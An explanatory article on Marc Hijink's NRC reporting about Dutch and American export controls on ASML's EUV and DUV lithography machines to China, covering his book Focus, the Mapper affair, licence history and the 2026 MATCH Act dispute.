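# Marc Hijink's NRC reporting on Dutch export controls on ASML machines to China

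## Who is Marc Hijink, and which ASML machines do the Dutch controls cover?

ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, builds lithography machines, which use light to project a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Its most advanced type, for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, has no competitor. Since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to export EUV machines to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced machines of an older type, DUV immersion. Marc Hijink, a financial reporter and technology columnist at the Dutch daily NRC, was already covering ASML when the controls began and has reported on them since.

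Hijink, born in 1969, edited the Dutch editions of PC Magazine and ZDNet before joining NRC. He says in Focus – the ASML Way's *about Marc Hijink* that he has covered ASML for more than a decade. In September 2026 he reported in *ASML gaat samenwerken met Taiwanese chipgigant TSMC* (2026) that ASML would work with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, on upgrading its newest machines. On 2 December he took listeners' questions on NPO Radio 1's *Zijn er nog vragen over ASML* (2026), including why the United States has so much say over a Dutch company's exports.

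Most NRC articles are behind a paywall, so the text below credits Hijink only when a freely accessible source confirms his byline. Other pieces are credited to NRC, and when a story is known only through another outlet's account, the text names that outlet.

### How he wrote "Focus"

During the pandemic, when chips were scarce and ASML was suddenly front-page news, Hijink asked the company whether he could follow it behind the scenes. He told the story to Lin in *What made ASML so successful today*, an interview for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. After a year he wrote a long article for NRC, and a publisher asked whether he could turn it into a book. Hijink then asked ASML for more access and the freedom to check what it told him with third and fourth sources, and the company agreed.

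The book draws on about 300 conversations and reporting trips over more than ten years, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. Hijink spoke to ASML's pioneers and current leaders, and to politicians in Brussels, Washington and The Hague. Most accounts say he spent three years inside the company. That is slightly too long if he started in 2021, the year given in Computable's review, because the Dutch edition was on sale by the end of October 2023.

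An English translation followed in April 2024, according to the bookseller bol's listing *Focus The ASML Way*, and a third, updated English edition in November 2025. The edition matters for research on export controls because the first one stops in the autumn of 2023. Washington tightened its rules again that October, just as the book came out. Hijink had allowed for further restrictions; Tamminga (2023), in *ASML. Het mirakel in Veldhoven dat Brabant ontwricht*, quotes his warning that nothing guaranteed the Americans would stop there.

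Part of the money came from the Fonds Bijzondere Journalistieke Projecten, which funds long journalistic projects. A group of journalists set it up in 1990, and the Dutch culture ministry supports it. ASML paid nothing, and Hijink says the company did not interfere with the text.

### Access and closeness

At a book evening in Eindhoven on 1 November 2023, the question came up, at least by implication, of whether three years inside ASML had brought Hijink too close to the company. He told the audience that he had spared no one and "was able to work in complete freedom", according to Innovation Origins' *ASML is the premium Europe owes the U.S* (2023). ASML employees in the room added that the board was not at all happy with certain paragraphs. Neither remark proves much, because an author will say such a thing at his own launch and a company loses nothing by agreeing that a book is critical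 of it. An ASML vice-president sat on the panel, and the Innovation Origins reporter thought ASML ought to be very pleased with the book.

The contents are better evidence that ASML had no veto, since it is hard to believe the company would have let all of them through. Hijink revealed that ASML bought the bankrupt Delft firm Mapper under pressure from the Pentagon, and that a former employee accused of stealing secrets had gone to work for Huawei. He described how a new warehouse and stock system failed so badly in 2021 that staff went back to pen and paper. He also wrote about the rages of Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, and quoted an anonymous member of the supervisory board on micromanagement and deadline stress at the company. Tamminga, who discloses having been Hijink's colleague, highlights much of the material on Van den Brink.

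Closeness to a company can still influence a journalist, even if the company has no veto. ASML arranged interviews for Hijink and opened its laboratories to him. He told Computable that there was a certain bond of trust, and told Lin that he was still grateful. In TaiwanPlus' *The Inside Story of ASML's Focus and Business Strategy With Marc Hijink*, he recalled that ASML's leaders hesitated to let him in, but felt some urgency to tell their story.

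Hijink's view on export policy is also close to ASML's. The company would like Europe, rather than the small Dutch state, to handle export policy, and Hijink argues in "Focus" that ASML has outgrown the Netherlands and should count as a European company. He may have reached this view independently, since critics with no tie to ASML also wanted a European answer. Still, the similarity suggests being careful with his account of what ASML's leaders thought of the controls and how much harm they expected. That account relies more heavily on the people who gave him access, whereas government papers can confirm or refute what he reports about dates, licences and meetings.

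ASML cooperated with Hijink but disowned a new Dutch book by other authors. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), the company called statements in that book "highly inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". This difference does not show whether "Focus" is the more accurate book or only the one ASML finds more comfortable.

### A utility and a weapon

Hijink's description of ASML at the Eindhoven evening explains most of the later dispute. He called the company a kind of utility, whose technology has to be available always and everywhere, for health care or the energy transition. But to the Americans, it helps make a product that is "no less than a weapon".

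If ASML is like a water company, it should serve every customer, but if it is like an arms maker, it should sell abroad only with its government's permission. ASML leans toward the first view. Hijink told TaiwanPlus that ASML and TSMC both feel a responsibility to be "the Switzerland of semiconductors". He attributes the arms-maker comparison to Washington and does not make it himself.

Washington's case starts from the fact that the same factories serve civilian and military customers. The Dutch Foundation for Literature's *Focus* notes that chips made with ASML's machines run phones and AI assistants and also guide cruise missiles. Tamminga adds air defence, and compares chips to oil in the twentieth century, which neither armies nor factories could do without. A lithography machine can't be set to make only civilian chips. AI makes the problem worse, because training and running large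 models takes great numbers of densely packed chips, which require finer lithography.

In Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, Luke James puts ASML's share of the lithography market at about 83 percent and its share of EUV at 100 percent. A government that wants to keep EUV out of China therefore has to persuade either ASML or the Dutch government, which licenses its exports.

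### What the machines can print

A lithography machine works somewhat like a slide projector in reverse. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. The chipmaker repeats the process for each layer until the transistors and wiring are complete.

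How fine the pattern can be depends on a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives for the smallest feature a machine can print. For a regular grating of lines and spaces, that feature is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as how the light strikes the mask and how the coating responds. Engineers can lower k1 by refining the process, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

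DUV immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. ASML got past that limit in 2003 by putting a layer of water between lens and wafer, and its best DUV machines now reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With k1 at about 0.27:

0.27 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 38 nanometres

The rounded k1 gives 38.6 nanometres; ASML specifies 38 or better, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.266. Tom's Hardware lists a resolution of 30 nanometres for DUV, but that would need a k1 of 0.21, below the physical limit, so 38 is the figure to use.

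EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Most materials absorb it, glass included, so the machine steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum. The standard model has a numerical aperture of 0.33, and k1 is about 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nanometres

EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter than DUV light, but the printed lines are only about three times finer because the mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture to 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nanometres.

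Under a control on EUV alone, a chipmaker could still get below 38 nanometres, because that limit applies to a single exposure and a chipmaker can build one layer in several rounds, a technique called multipatterning. In one form of double patterning, the machine prints every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, the chipmaker prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each, and etches the original lines away, leaving two lines in place of each one. Either method reduces the half-pitch from 38 to about 19 nanometres. Using the second method twice, which is called quadruple patterning, reduces it to just under 10 nanometres, finer than a standard EUV machine prints in one exposure.

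ASML sells DUV machines for this purpose; the product page for its *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists double and multiple patterning among the requirements the machine meets. The 19 and 10 are ideal figures for regular lines, however, and real circuits also need cuts and corners. Each extra round must align with the last to within a nanometre or two, and each one takes time and can spoil the wafer. Chips of the "7 nanometre" generation (a trade name, not a measurement) take up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. The technical reason for extending the controls to DUV immersion is that a chipmaker without EUV can still make advanced chips, though more slowly and at greater cost.

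### What a licence is, and who decides

The Netherlands requires a licence for the controlled exports rather than banning them outright, so Hijink's phrase for the American view, that ASML's product is a forbidden good for the Chinese, is looser than the law. Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, an exporter who wants to send a controlled item outside the Union applies to its own member state. ASML applies through the Dutch customs service and has to state what it is shipping, to whom and for what use. The government decides case by case, and the minister for foreign trade is responsible for the decision. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or leave the application undecided, and ASML cannot ship the machine while the application is pending.

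The list of controlled goods comes largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree by consensus on which arms and dual-use goods each should control. Each state puts the list into its own law, or in the Dutch case adopts it through EU law, and then judges licence applications itself. The arrangement has no office that grants or vetoes licences, so two members can reach different decisions about the same machine and customer.

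In 2023 the Wassenaar list covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if its smallest feature was 45 nanometres or less, calculated using a version of the resolution formula with k1 fixed at 0.35. EUV machines easily meet the first test. DUV immersion machines meet neither, since their wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres and the formula gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50 nanometres. To control them, the Netherlands had to add its own rule, which the EU regulation allows member states to do on grounds of public security.

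Hijink told Lin that export controls "are all determined locally". The Netherlands has a large economic stake in them. In September 2026 he said in NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?* that ASML and the firms around it would supply about a fifth of the country's expected 1.4 percent growth in the coming year. Dutch ministers treat the decision as their own. When the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to press allies into matching stricter American controls, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

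Joris Teer, a strategic analyst on the panel at Hijink's book evening, doubted that the legal right to decide matters much. He argued that Europe cannot defend itself without American troops and accepts the restrictions on ASML in exchange for that protection. "We may like that or not; the Americans can simply enforce it," he said.

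## Why did the Netherlands withhold the EUV licence, and what did NRC reveal about American pressure?

In 2018, after the Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, officials in Washington looked for a legal way to stop the sale. They found none, so they set about persuading the Dutch to stop it. The licence lapsed in the summer of 2019, and the government has never replaced it.

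Reuters uncovered the American pressure campaign in January 2020. NRC later made a separate discovery about Mapper, the bankrupt Delft firm whose technology ASML bought in 2019.

### The order and the campaign against it

ASML has never named the customer, but the Nikkei Asian Review and others identified it as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. A former senior official told The Wire China that the lobbying began almost as soon as SMIC placed the order. Some months later, Japan joined the talks to give assurances that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to China either.

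Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published on 6 January 2020 and based largely on anonymous sources. Nikkei had reported two months earlier that the shipment was delayed, but the American role had not been reported. At the time, Washington could require a licence for many foreign high-tech goods going to China if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, and one source said its American content fell short of that threshold.

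American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. Pentagon staff came to the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, deputy national security adviser Charles Kupperman raised the sale with the Dutch delegation. Rutte also received an intelligence report on what China could do with the machine. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump himself had mentioned ASML.

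The Bloomberg journalists Baazil and Koc (2025) give a later, more dramatic account in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, the book that ASML disowned. They describe the Americans bringing up the SMIC order at the table in the Cabinet Room, and treat the message as coming from the president. They also report a threat that if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice", American parts would stop arriving, including a laser that only Cymer in San Diego makes, and EUV production would stop. Rutte thanked his hosts and promised a considered decision.

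Reuters did not report the threat, and Baazil and Koc's sources are also anonymous. If those sources are right, the failed audit mattered less than it seems, because Washington could have stopped ASML from building the machine even though it could not forbid the sale.

### A ban without a date

The licence expired on 30 June 2019, eighteen days before Rutte's visit, so the visit cannot have caused it to lapse. ASML had applied for a new one that month, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). The foreign ministry would normally consider a renewal within eight weeks, in this case by late August, so the July meeting could still have influenced the new application. Reuters wrote that the government decided against renewal shortly after the visit. Van der Lugt (2024) writes in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining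 Chip* that the Americans convinced Rutte before the licence expired. That is possible, given Pompeo's visit in June, but she offers no separate evidence for it.

The "ban" has no official starting date because nobody announced a refusal. In January 2020 ASML told the broadcaster NOS that its old licence had expired and it was waiting for a new one, as NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020) noted. Writers therefore date the ban differently. A 2018 date counts from the start of the American campaign, when ASML held a valid licence. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* puts the Dutch decision in November 2019, but that is when Nikkei broke the news of the delay and probably not when anyone made a decision. In June 2026 DutchNews.nl wrote that EUV machines had never been exportable to China, which the 2018 licence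 contradicts. The summer of 2019 is the most defensible date. ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, also counted from 2019 when he complained to NRC in 2022 that the company had "already sacrificed", as Toby Sterling reported for Reuters.

Leaving the application unanswered had the same effect on SMIC as refusing it, but was more convenient for the Dutch government. Beijing could have held a refusal against the government, and granting the licence would have defied Washington. While the application was pending, ministers could say they were still considering it, as foreign trade minister Sigrid Kaag did in AFP's *Dutch tech firm caught in US-China row* (2020). ASML had little reason to press for a decision. Wennink said the delay would have "zero impact" on its finances, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020).

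In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry advised the foreign ministry against granting any licence for EUV exports to China. The financial daily Het Financieele Dagblad (FD) later obtained the advice through a freedom of information request, as Euronews (2023) reported. The ministry first cited Dutch military and security interests, warning that a NATO country would be much more likely to face weapons China had produced independently if the exports went ahead. It then added that the United States had made an "urgent appeal". By that time the Americans had been lobbying for well over a year and had handed over their own analysis, so the ministry's security argument may have come partly from them.

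Computable objected to that argument at the time, saying that China could make chips for military equipment with other techniques. That is a fair point about missiles, which mostly run on older chips, but it is weaker against the American file as Baazil and Koc describe it. In that file, the Americans argued that China was several chip generations behind and could close the gap with a single type of machine, which would erode America's overall military lead.

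### NRC in January 2020

Within two weeks of the Reuters story, both ambassadors had spoken publicly in the FD. China's Xu Hong worried that the Netherlands was letting the trade relationship become political, and warned of damage to it. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed the pressure and called EUV "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", as translated in DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). Dutch politicians disliked being lobbied so openly. The FD found that nearly every party in parliament agreed that the Netherlands itself decides who gets a licence. Arne Weverling, an MP for Rutte's party, the VVD, said the minister did not need ambassadors for that.

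NRC's article of 21 January is known through a summary, Leiden University's *Rob de Wijk discusses the Dutch situation in the geopolitical fight*, which names no author. NRC relied on Reuters for its account of the frozen application, but added that about ten civil servants in a special department of the foreign ministry were handling the file. The intelligence services, other ministries and ASML were pressing them, and the Chinese and American embassies had also become involved.

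"Congratulations Netherlands, we'll never be able to dig ourselves out of this," De Wijk, a professor of international relations at Leiden, told the paper. He advised the government to do nothing for the time being, since any choice meant a fight with either the United States or China, and to hope that the politics in Washington would change. The government was already doing roughly that. But waiting favoured the Americans, who wanted the machine to stay in the Netherlands.

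On television the same day, De Wijk argued for a more ambitious approach, in which the European Union would negotiate over contracts like this one and demand access to the Chinese market or an end to the copying of European products in return. According to the think tank HCSS, he said that small countries that bargain alone get played off against each other. Luuk van Middelaar, a historian and NRC columnist, similarly saw the case as a warning and wanted Rutte to push for common EU export licences as the best protection for Dutch commercial interests. His NRC column is known only from a short notice on VATupdate, which credits the Financial Times.

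Common EU licences would have moved the pressure from ten officials in The Hague to a bloc that is much harder to threaten. But the Netherlands would have had to give up the power its parliament had just insisted on, and the other member states might not have allowed the machine to go to China.

Another NRC story, which Computable discussed without giving its date, covered the American fear that China would copy the machine. ASML thought this unlikely to happen soon, since even its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had not got EUV to work. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the larger American worry that SMIC could use the machine to make advanced chips without copying it.

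### The Mapper rescue

Hijink told Computable that the biggest revelation in "Focus" was the Mapper affair. Van Gerven summarised NRC's reconstruction of the affair in *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, written for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips.

Mapper, a spin-off of Delft University of Technology, built machines that write a pattern onto the wafer with thousands of electron beams. The machines need no mask, so each chip can be different. But writing a pattern is much slower than projecting a whole image, and ASML had concluded around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough for mass production. Mapper eventually marketed its machines as a way to make unique chips for security uses, and this apparently caught the Pentagon's attention.

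Mapper was always short of money. NRC found in Mapper's annual accounts that the auditor had warned year after year that the company's survival was uncertain, according to Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet, wellicht doorstart* (2018). The Pentagon tried to save Mapper through a contractor, but the plan failed. Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018, leaving its patents for sale. It had already approached Chinese investors, and the Russian fund Rusnano had been a major shareholder since 2012. The Pentagon realised its mistake and urged the Dutch government to intervene. Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, turned to ASML, which outbid the other bidders. ASML (2019) announced on 28 January that it was buying the patents and other intellectual property and intended to take on most of the staff.

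A much more detailed version appeared on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2024). Its outline matches NRC's, but it cites no source, so the details should be treated with caution. In this version the contractor was SecureFoundry, led by the former marine Lex Keen. The Pentagon would pay $20 million in advance for two machines for the National Security Agency, provided that Rusnano gave up control, and Keen persuaded the Russians to place their interest in a trust. In early December he told the staff in Delft that the deal was done, but a day later he heard that the Pentagon had stopped responding. A newly appointed official had moved the money to an Intel project, and a second attempt to find funds ran into the government shutdown of 22 December.

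Dallas Innovates confirms Keen's background and reports that SecureFoundry now offers an electron-beam machine based on a design "originally pioneered in Europe", without mentioning Mapper. Wenxuecity says the economics ministry agreed to leave its €32 million loan in place for the time being, but Computable reported days after the bankruptcy that the state had demanded its credits back and that this was the last straw. Both could be true if the ministry changed its mind when the American money didn't arrive.

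Wenxuecity also reports that the Dutch government saw little danger of the technology leaking to Russia or China. The Pentagon sent urgent letters to two Dutch ministries, and the American ambassador told Rutte that the technology had to stay in the Netherlands, or be destroyed if necessary. Keijzer then told Wennink that he had to buy Mapper, because no Dutch law yet allowed the government to block a Russian or Chinese buyer. ASML first offered €35 million and eventually paid €75 million. No other account confirms these prices.

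A week before the purchase, Wennink told Bits&Chips that Mapper's market was small and depended mainly on the American military: "We're talking one tool a year at most." He did not mention that Keijzer had visited him a few weeks earlier. The remark supports NRC's story, since a company that expected so few sales would hardly have bid for Mapper in order to sell its machines. ASML did put more than a hundred Mapper engineers to work on inspecting chips with electron beams, according to what appears to be a later NRC article, copied in English on the forum SemiWiki. Although the purchase kept Mapper's patents in Dutch hands, one employee who came over from Mapper, a Russian, later stood trial for passing documents from ASML and the chipmaker NXP to Russia.

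### From Mapper back to the licence

With Mapper, as with the EUV machine, the Americans had no legal means to act, so they went to the Dutch government. The government had no means either, so it asked a company to solve the problem with its own money, and the public learned of the request only years later. Pentagon officials were discussing the EUV sale at the Dutch embassy in the same winter that Mapper collapsed and ASML bought what was left. When Rutte visited the White House that July, his government had already fulfilled one American request about chip technology.

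The EUV licence may still have lapsed for a different reason. Mapper involved no export licence, and the economics ministry handled it, whereas the foreign ministry decides on licences. Helping with Mapper also had few drawbacks, since no Chinese customer lost an order it had already placed and ASML gained engineers it could use. A government may grant a favour like that and still refuse one that would cause a quarrel with Beijing.

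Dutch officials also seem to have viewed the two cases differently. If Wenxuecity is right that they saw little risk in Mapper's bankruptcy, they acted mainly on American fears in that case. On EUV, the Dutch defence ministry wanted the same outcome as Washington, but its advice dates from 2020, after the licence had lapsed. No public document explains why the foreign ministry left ASML's application unanswered in the summer of 2019.

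## How did the controls spread from EUV to DUV machines after 2022?

In 2018 American officials found no legal way to stop an EUV sale, so they lobbied the Dutch government to block it. They began by lobbying the Dutch over DUV immersion machines too. By the end of 2023, however, the US had written a rule that applied directly to some of those machines, and the Netherlands regained the power to decide on their export only by adding them to its own control list.

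### From the American rules to a Dutch one

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. It also barred Americans from supporting those plants, even if they worked for foreign companies, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. ASML could still ship DUV machines from the Netherlands because they contained too little American technology to fall under the rules. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials lost Chinese orders while ASML kept its own. This gave Washington a commercial reason, as well as a military one, to want the Dutch to adopt similar controls.

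The Dutch side set out its position in two NRC interviews, both known here through Reuters' coverage. In November 2022, Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. A month later, Wennink complained that ASML had already made its sacrifice with EUV. Such statements are common during negotiations, and neither interview shows what the Dutch government was ready to concede.

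In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders can only infer them from what the governments did next.

Schreinemacher wrote to parliament on 8 March that the government would require licences for the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition equipment (deposition machines lay thin films on the wafer). She did not specify which ASML machines she meant. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML took "most advanced" to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later models, which it had already labelled "critical immersion" for its investors. It expected no material effect on its finances. The government published the regulation on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September, and it covered the same immersion models.

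The NXT:1980i falls just below that line because of its overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one exposure on top of another. It has the same numerical aperture as the NXT:2000i and prints equally fine features, but the regulation also tests overlay and covers immersion machines that achieve 1.5 nanometres or better. Overlay matters most in multipatterning, but a chipmaker can still do it on a machine just outside the limit if it accepts more faulty chips, which is why the NXT:1980i soon became the next subject of dispute.

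Schreinemacher kept her word to NRC, at least on the form of the control. The Dutch regulation covers a type of machine and applies to every destination outside the European Union, whereas the American rules of 2022 depended on which Chinese plant would receive the equipment.

### The objection from trade law

In February 2023, after the understanding but before Schreinemacher's letter, Anna-Alexandra Marhold of Leiden University argued in NRC that the controls probably conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

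The WTO's main treaty on trade in goods forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and taxes. A licence that a government may refuse at its discretion counts as a restriction. A control aimed at one country also conflicts with the duty to treat all members alike. A government can seek to justify such controls under the treaty's security exception, which lets a member do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain cases, including trade in goods that supply a foreign military.

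The Dutch government justifies the controls on security grounds. Schreinemacher's letter said they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and preserve the country's technological lead. Her later successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was more careful in written answers to parliament in June 2026. He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said it aimed at non-proliferation and preventing unwanted uses, with national security as the deciding consideration (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

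His version is easier to defend. Keeping advanced chips out of missiles fits the security exception fairly well, whereas governments have long restricted trade to protect a technological lead. It also helps that Dutch policy formally treats all countries alike, although one country's orders prompted it.

The Netherlands has more reason than the United States to take Marhold's argument seriously, because it would find an unfavorable WTO ruling harder to block. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing. But the EU and China have both joined an interim arrangement for hearing appeals.

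### How Washington reached the machines directly

Under American law, the United States can claim authority over a foreign-built machine in two main ways. The first is based on American content and has a 25 percent threshold, which the EUV machine had not reached. The second is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies regardless of the share of American parts. It covers products made with certain American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. Washington used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

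The American rules of 17 October 2023 covered some ASML machines because of their American content, rather than through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which ASML feared more. For certain immersion machines bound for plants that make advanced chips, the Commerce Department lowered the threshold for controlled American content from 25 percent to zero, so a single controlled American component was enough to bring a machine under the rules. The rules made an exception if the country exporting the machine also controlled its export.

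The US rules covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch regulation had not restricted. Hijink had allowed for a further step of this kind in "Focus". According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the company had to talk to the US government to establish what the rules meant. They turned out to affect only a limited number of advanced plants.

In the same statement, published on 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. These newer machines had needed a Dutch licence since September. The government had at first allowed ASML to keep delivering them until the end of the year, then withdrew permission for a small number of Chinese customers. ASML gave no reason. Bloomberg, where Baazil and Koc work, reported that the Biden administration had asked for some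 of the shipments to stop. If so, the US got these last machines blocked through a Dutch decision, as it had with the EUV machine, even though it now had its own rule for older models.

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, effective the next day. This triggered the exception in the American rule, so ASML would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export these machines (ASML, 2024). ASML called the change technical and expected no financial effect. Reinette Klever, then foreign trade minister, defended it on security grounds.

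The change may well have made little difference to a plant that Washington had already singled out. But the American rule had applied only to certain advanced plants, while the Dutch requirement covers any buyer outside the EU. The Netherlands had regained the right to decide by adopting a wider control than the one it replaced. Hijink's remark to Lin that export controls "are all determined locally" is true only of the periods before the American rules of October 2023 and after September 2024. In between, ASML needed American permission to sell a Dutch machine to some of its Chinese customers.

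In December 2024 Washington extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to a range of foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan as a reward for having controls of their own. The exemption also gave Washington leverage over both countries, since the Commerce Department could withdraw it.

### The dispute over servicing

All these rules covered machines that ASML had not yet shipped. Chinese chipmakers already had many DUV machines, which need regular maintenance, spare parts and software to stay accurate. In 2024 American officials began pressing allies to restrict servicing as well.

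A servicing ban appeals to Washington mainly because it would reach machines that China bought legally before the controls, which no export rule can do. Without maintenance, a machine's overlay (how accurately it aligns one chip layer with another) drifts, and multipatterning suffers first.

For the Dutch, the main problem is a ban on servicing machines already sold. ASML sold them with its government's approval or when none was required, and customers expect it to honour its service contracts. In 2026 an MP asked how real the risk was that customers would sue ASML or its suppliers for breach of contract. Sjoerdsma replied with a long description of the American proposal but did not estimate the risk. A ban could also deprive the West of information, since engineers who maintain a machine see more of what the customer does with it than any export official does.

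The two governments could in principle compromise by licensing service for some plants and refusing it for others. The outcome would then depend on how the licensing office treats applications by default, which became a central question in the MATCH Act.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. The bill would press allies to adopt export controls as strict as America's, and would apply American controls to their companies if they refused. It addresses a problem that dates from October 2022, when American toolmakers lost sales that foreign competitors could still make.

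The Senate version would give allies 150 days to make progress. If an ally made none, the Commerce Department would have to act alone, using the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The office of Senator Kim, one of the sponsors, said the bill would prohibit the sale and servicing of the covered technology anywhere in a country of concern. The bill would also cut off every plant run by five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC).

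A replacement text that a House member offered the same month, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the procedure in more detail:

- Within 90 days, American agencies would list "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. In choosing the equipment they would consider whether any country of concern makes something comparable in high volume.
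- Diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to control that equipment for the whole of China, and to refuse exports to the listed plants unless there was a strong reason to approve them. Servicing at those plants would need a licence.
- After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the agencies would have to certify that every ally had complied. Otherwise the Commerce Department would impose American controls on the exports of those that had not.

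The MATCH Act's test for chokepoint equipment probably covers every DUV immersion machine, including models that the Dutch do not control, because no Chinese company makes a comparable machine in volume. The bill also broadens the legal reach that Washington lacked in 2018. It would cover any foreign machine that has controlled American content or contains chips designed or made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. Radio listeners asked Hijink why Washington has such a say over ASML, and under the bill this definition would largely explain it.

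The House text would also let Washington restrict what foreign manufacturers may do with essential American components, and gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example of a possible chokepoint. This power resembles the threat about the San Diego laser that Baazil and Koc report from the 2019 White House meeting, though the bill does not prove that anyone made the threat.

An ally could avoid American controls if its own had "the same practical effect", even if the wording differed. The Dutch handling of EUV would presumably qualify, since the Netherlands has not granted a licence even though no law bans the export. Dutch officials could keep deciding case by case, but the American agencies would monitor the results. If an ally later weakened its controls, even just through the way it handled applications, the agencies would have to reimpose American ones within 60 days.

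The bill lists specific countries and presumes that applications to export to them will be refused. This conflicts with the principles Sjoerdsma restated in June, that controls single out no country and that officials judge each application on its merits. Adopting the bill would also weaken the Dutch defence at the WTO, which is stronger as long as the rules apply equally to every destination.

### The Dutch campaign and the defence bill

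Michiel Hoogeveen, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, first asked the government about the bill on 10 April. The government answered on 12 May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). Dutch ministers raised their objections during the king and queen's visit to the United States, and Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill.

In July the measure's supporters moved to add it, along with two others against China, to the annual American defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move as a new escalation in the technological rivalry. The move also improved the measure's chances of passing, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members rarely reject the whole package over one provision.

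Dutch objections became sharper in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quoted the foreign ministry telling POLITICO that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". Quell reported that on 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That is the worst case, since the House text would leave room for sales of non-chokepoint equipment and sales to unlisted customers, though how much room would depend on American officials.

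The same day, MPs backed a motion by Hoogeveen calling on Congress not to adopt the bill "in this form". Parties from the Socialists to the conservative Christian SGP signed it, and only the MP for Geert Wilders's PVV did not, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The signatories accepted the American concerns about sensitive chip technology but argued that Dutch export policy was already very strict.

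Parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. In the letter, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) quoted on 3 December, the foreign trade committee warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a letter from the cabinet the next day. He called the bill "extraordinarily unwise" and, given the existing rules and agreements, unnecessary (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

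Jetten's argument is sound for the newer immersion machines, which the Netherlands already controls. The existing rules restrict older immersion machines and servicing much less, and the sponsors want to close these gaps.

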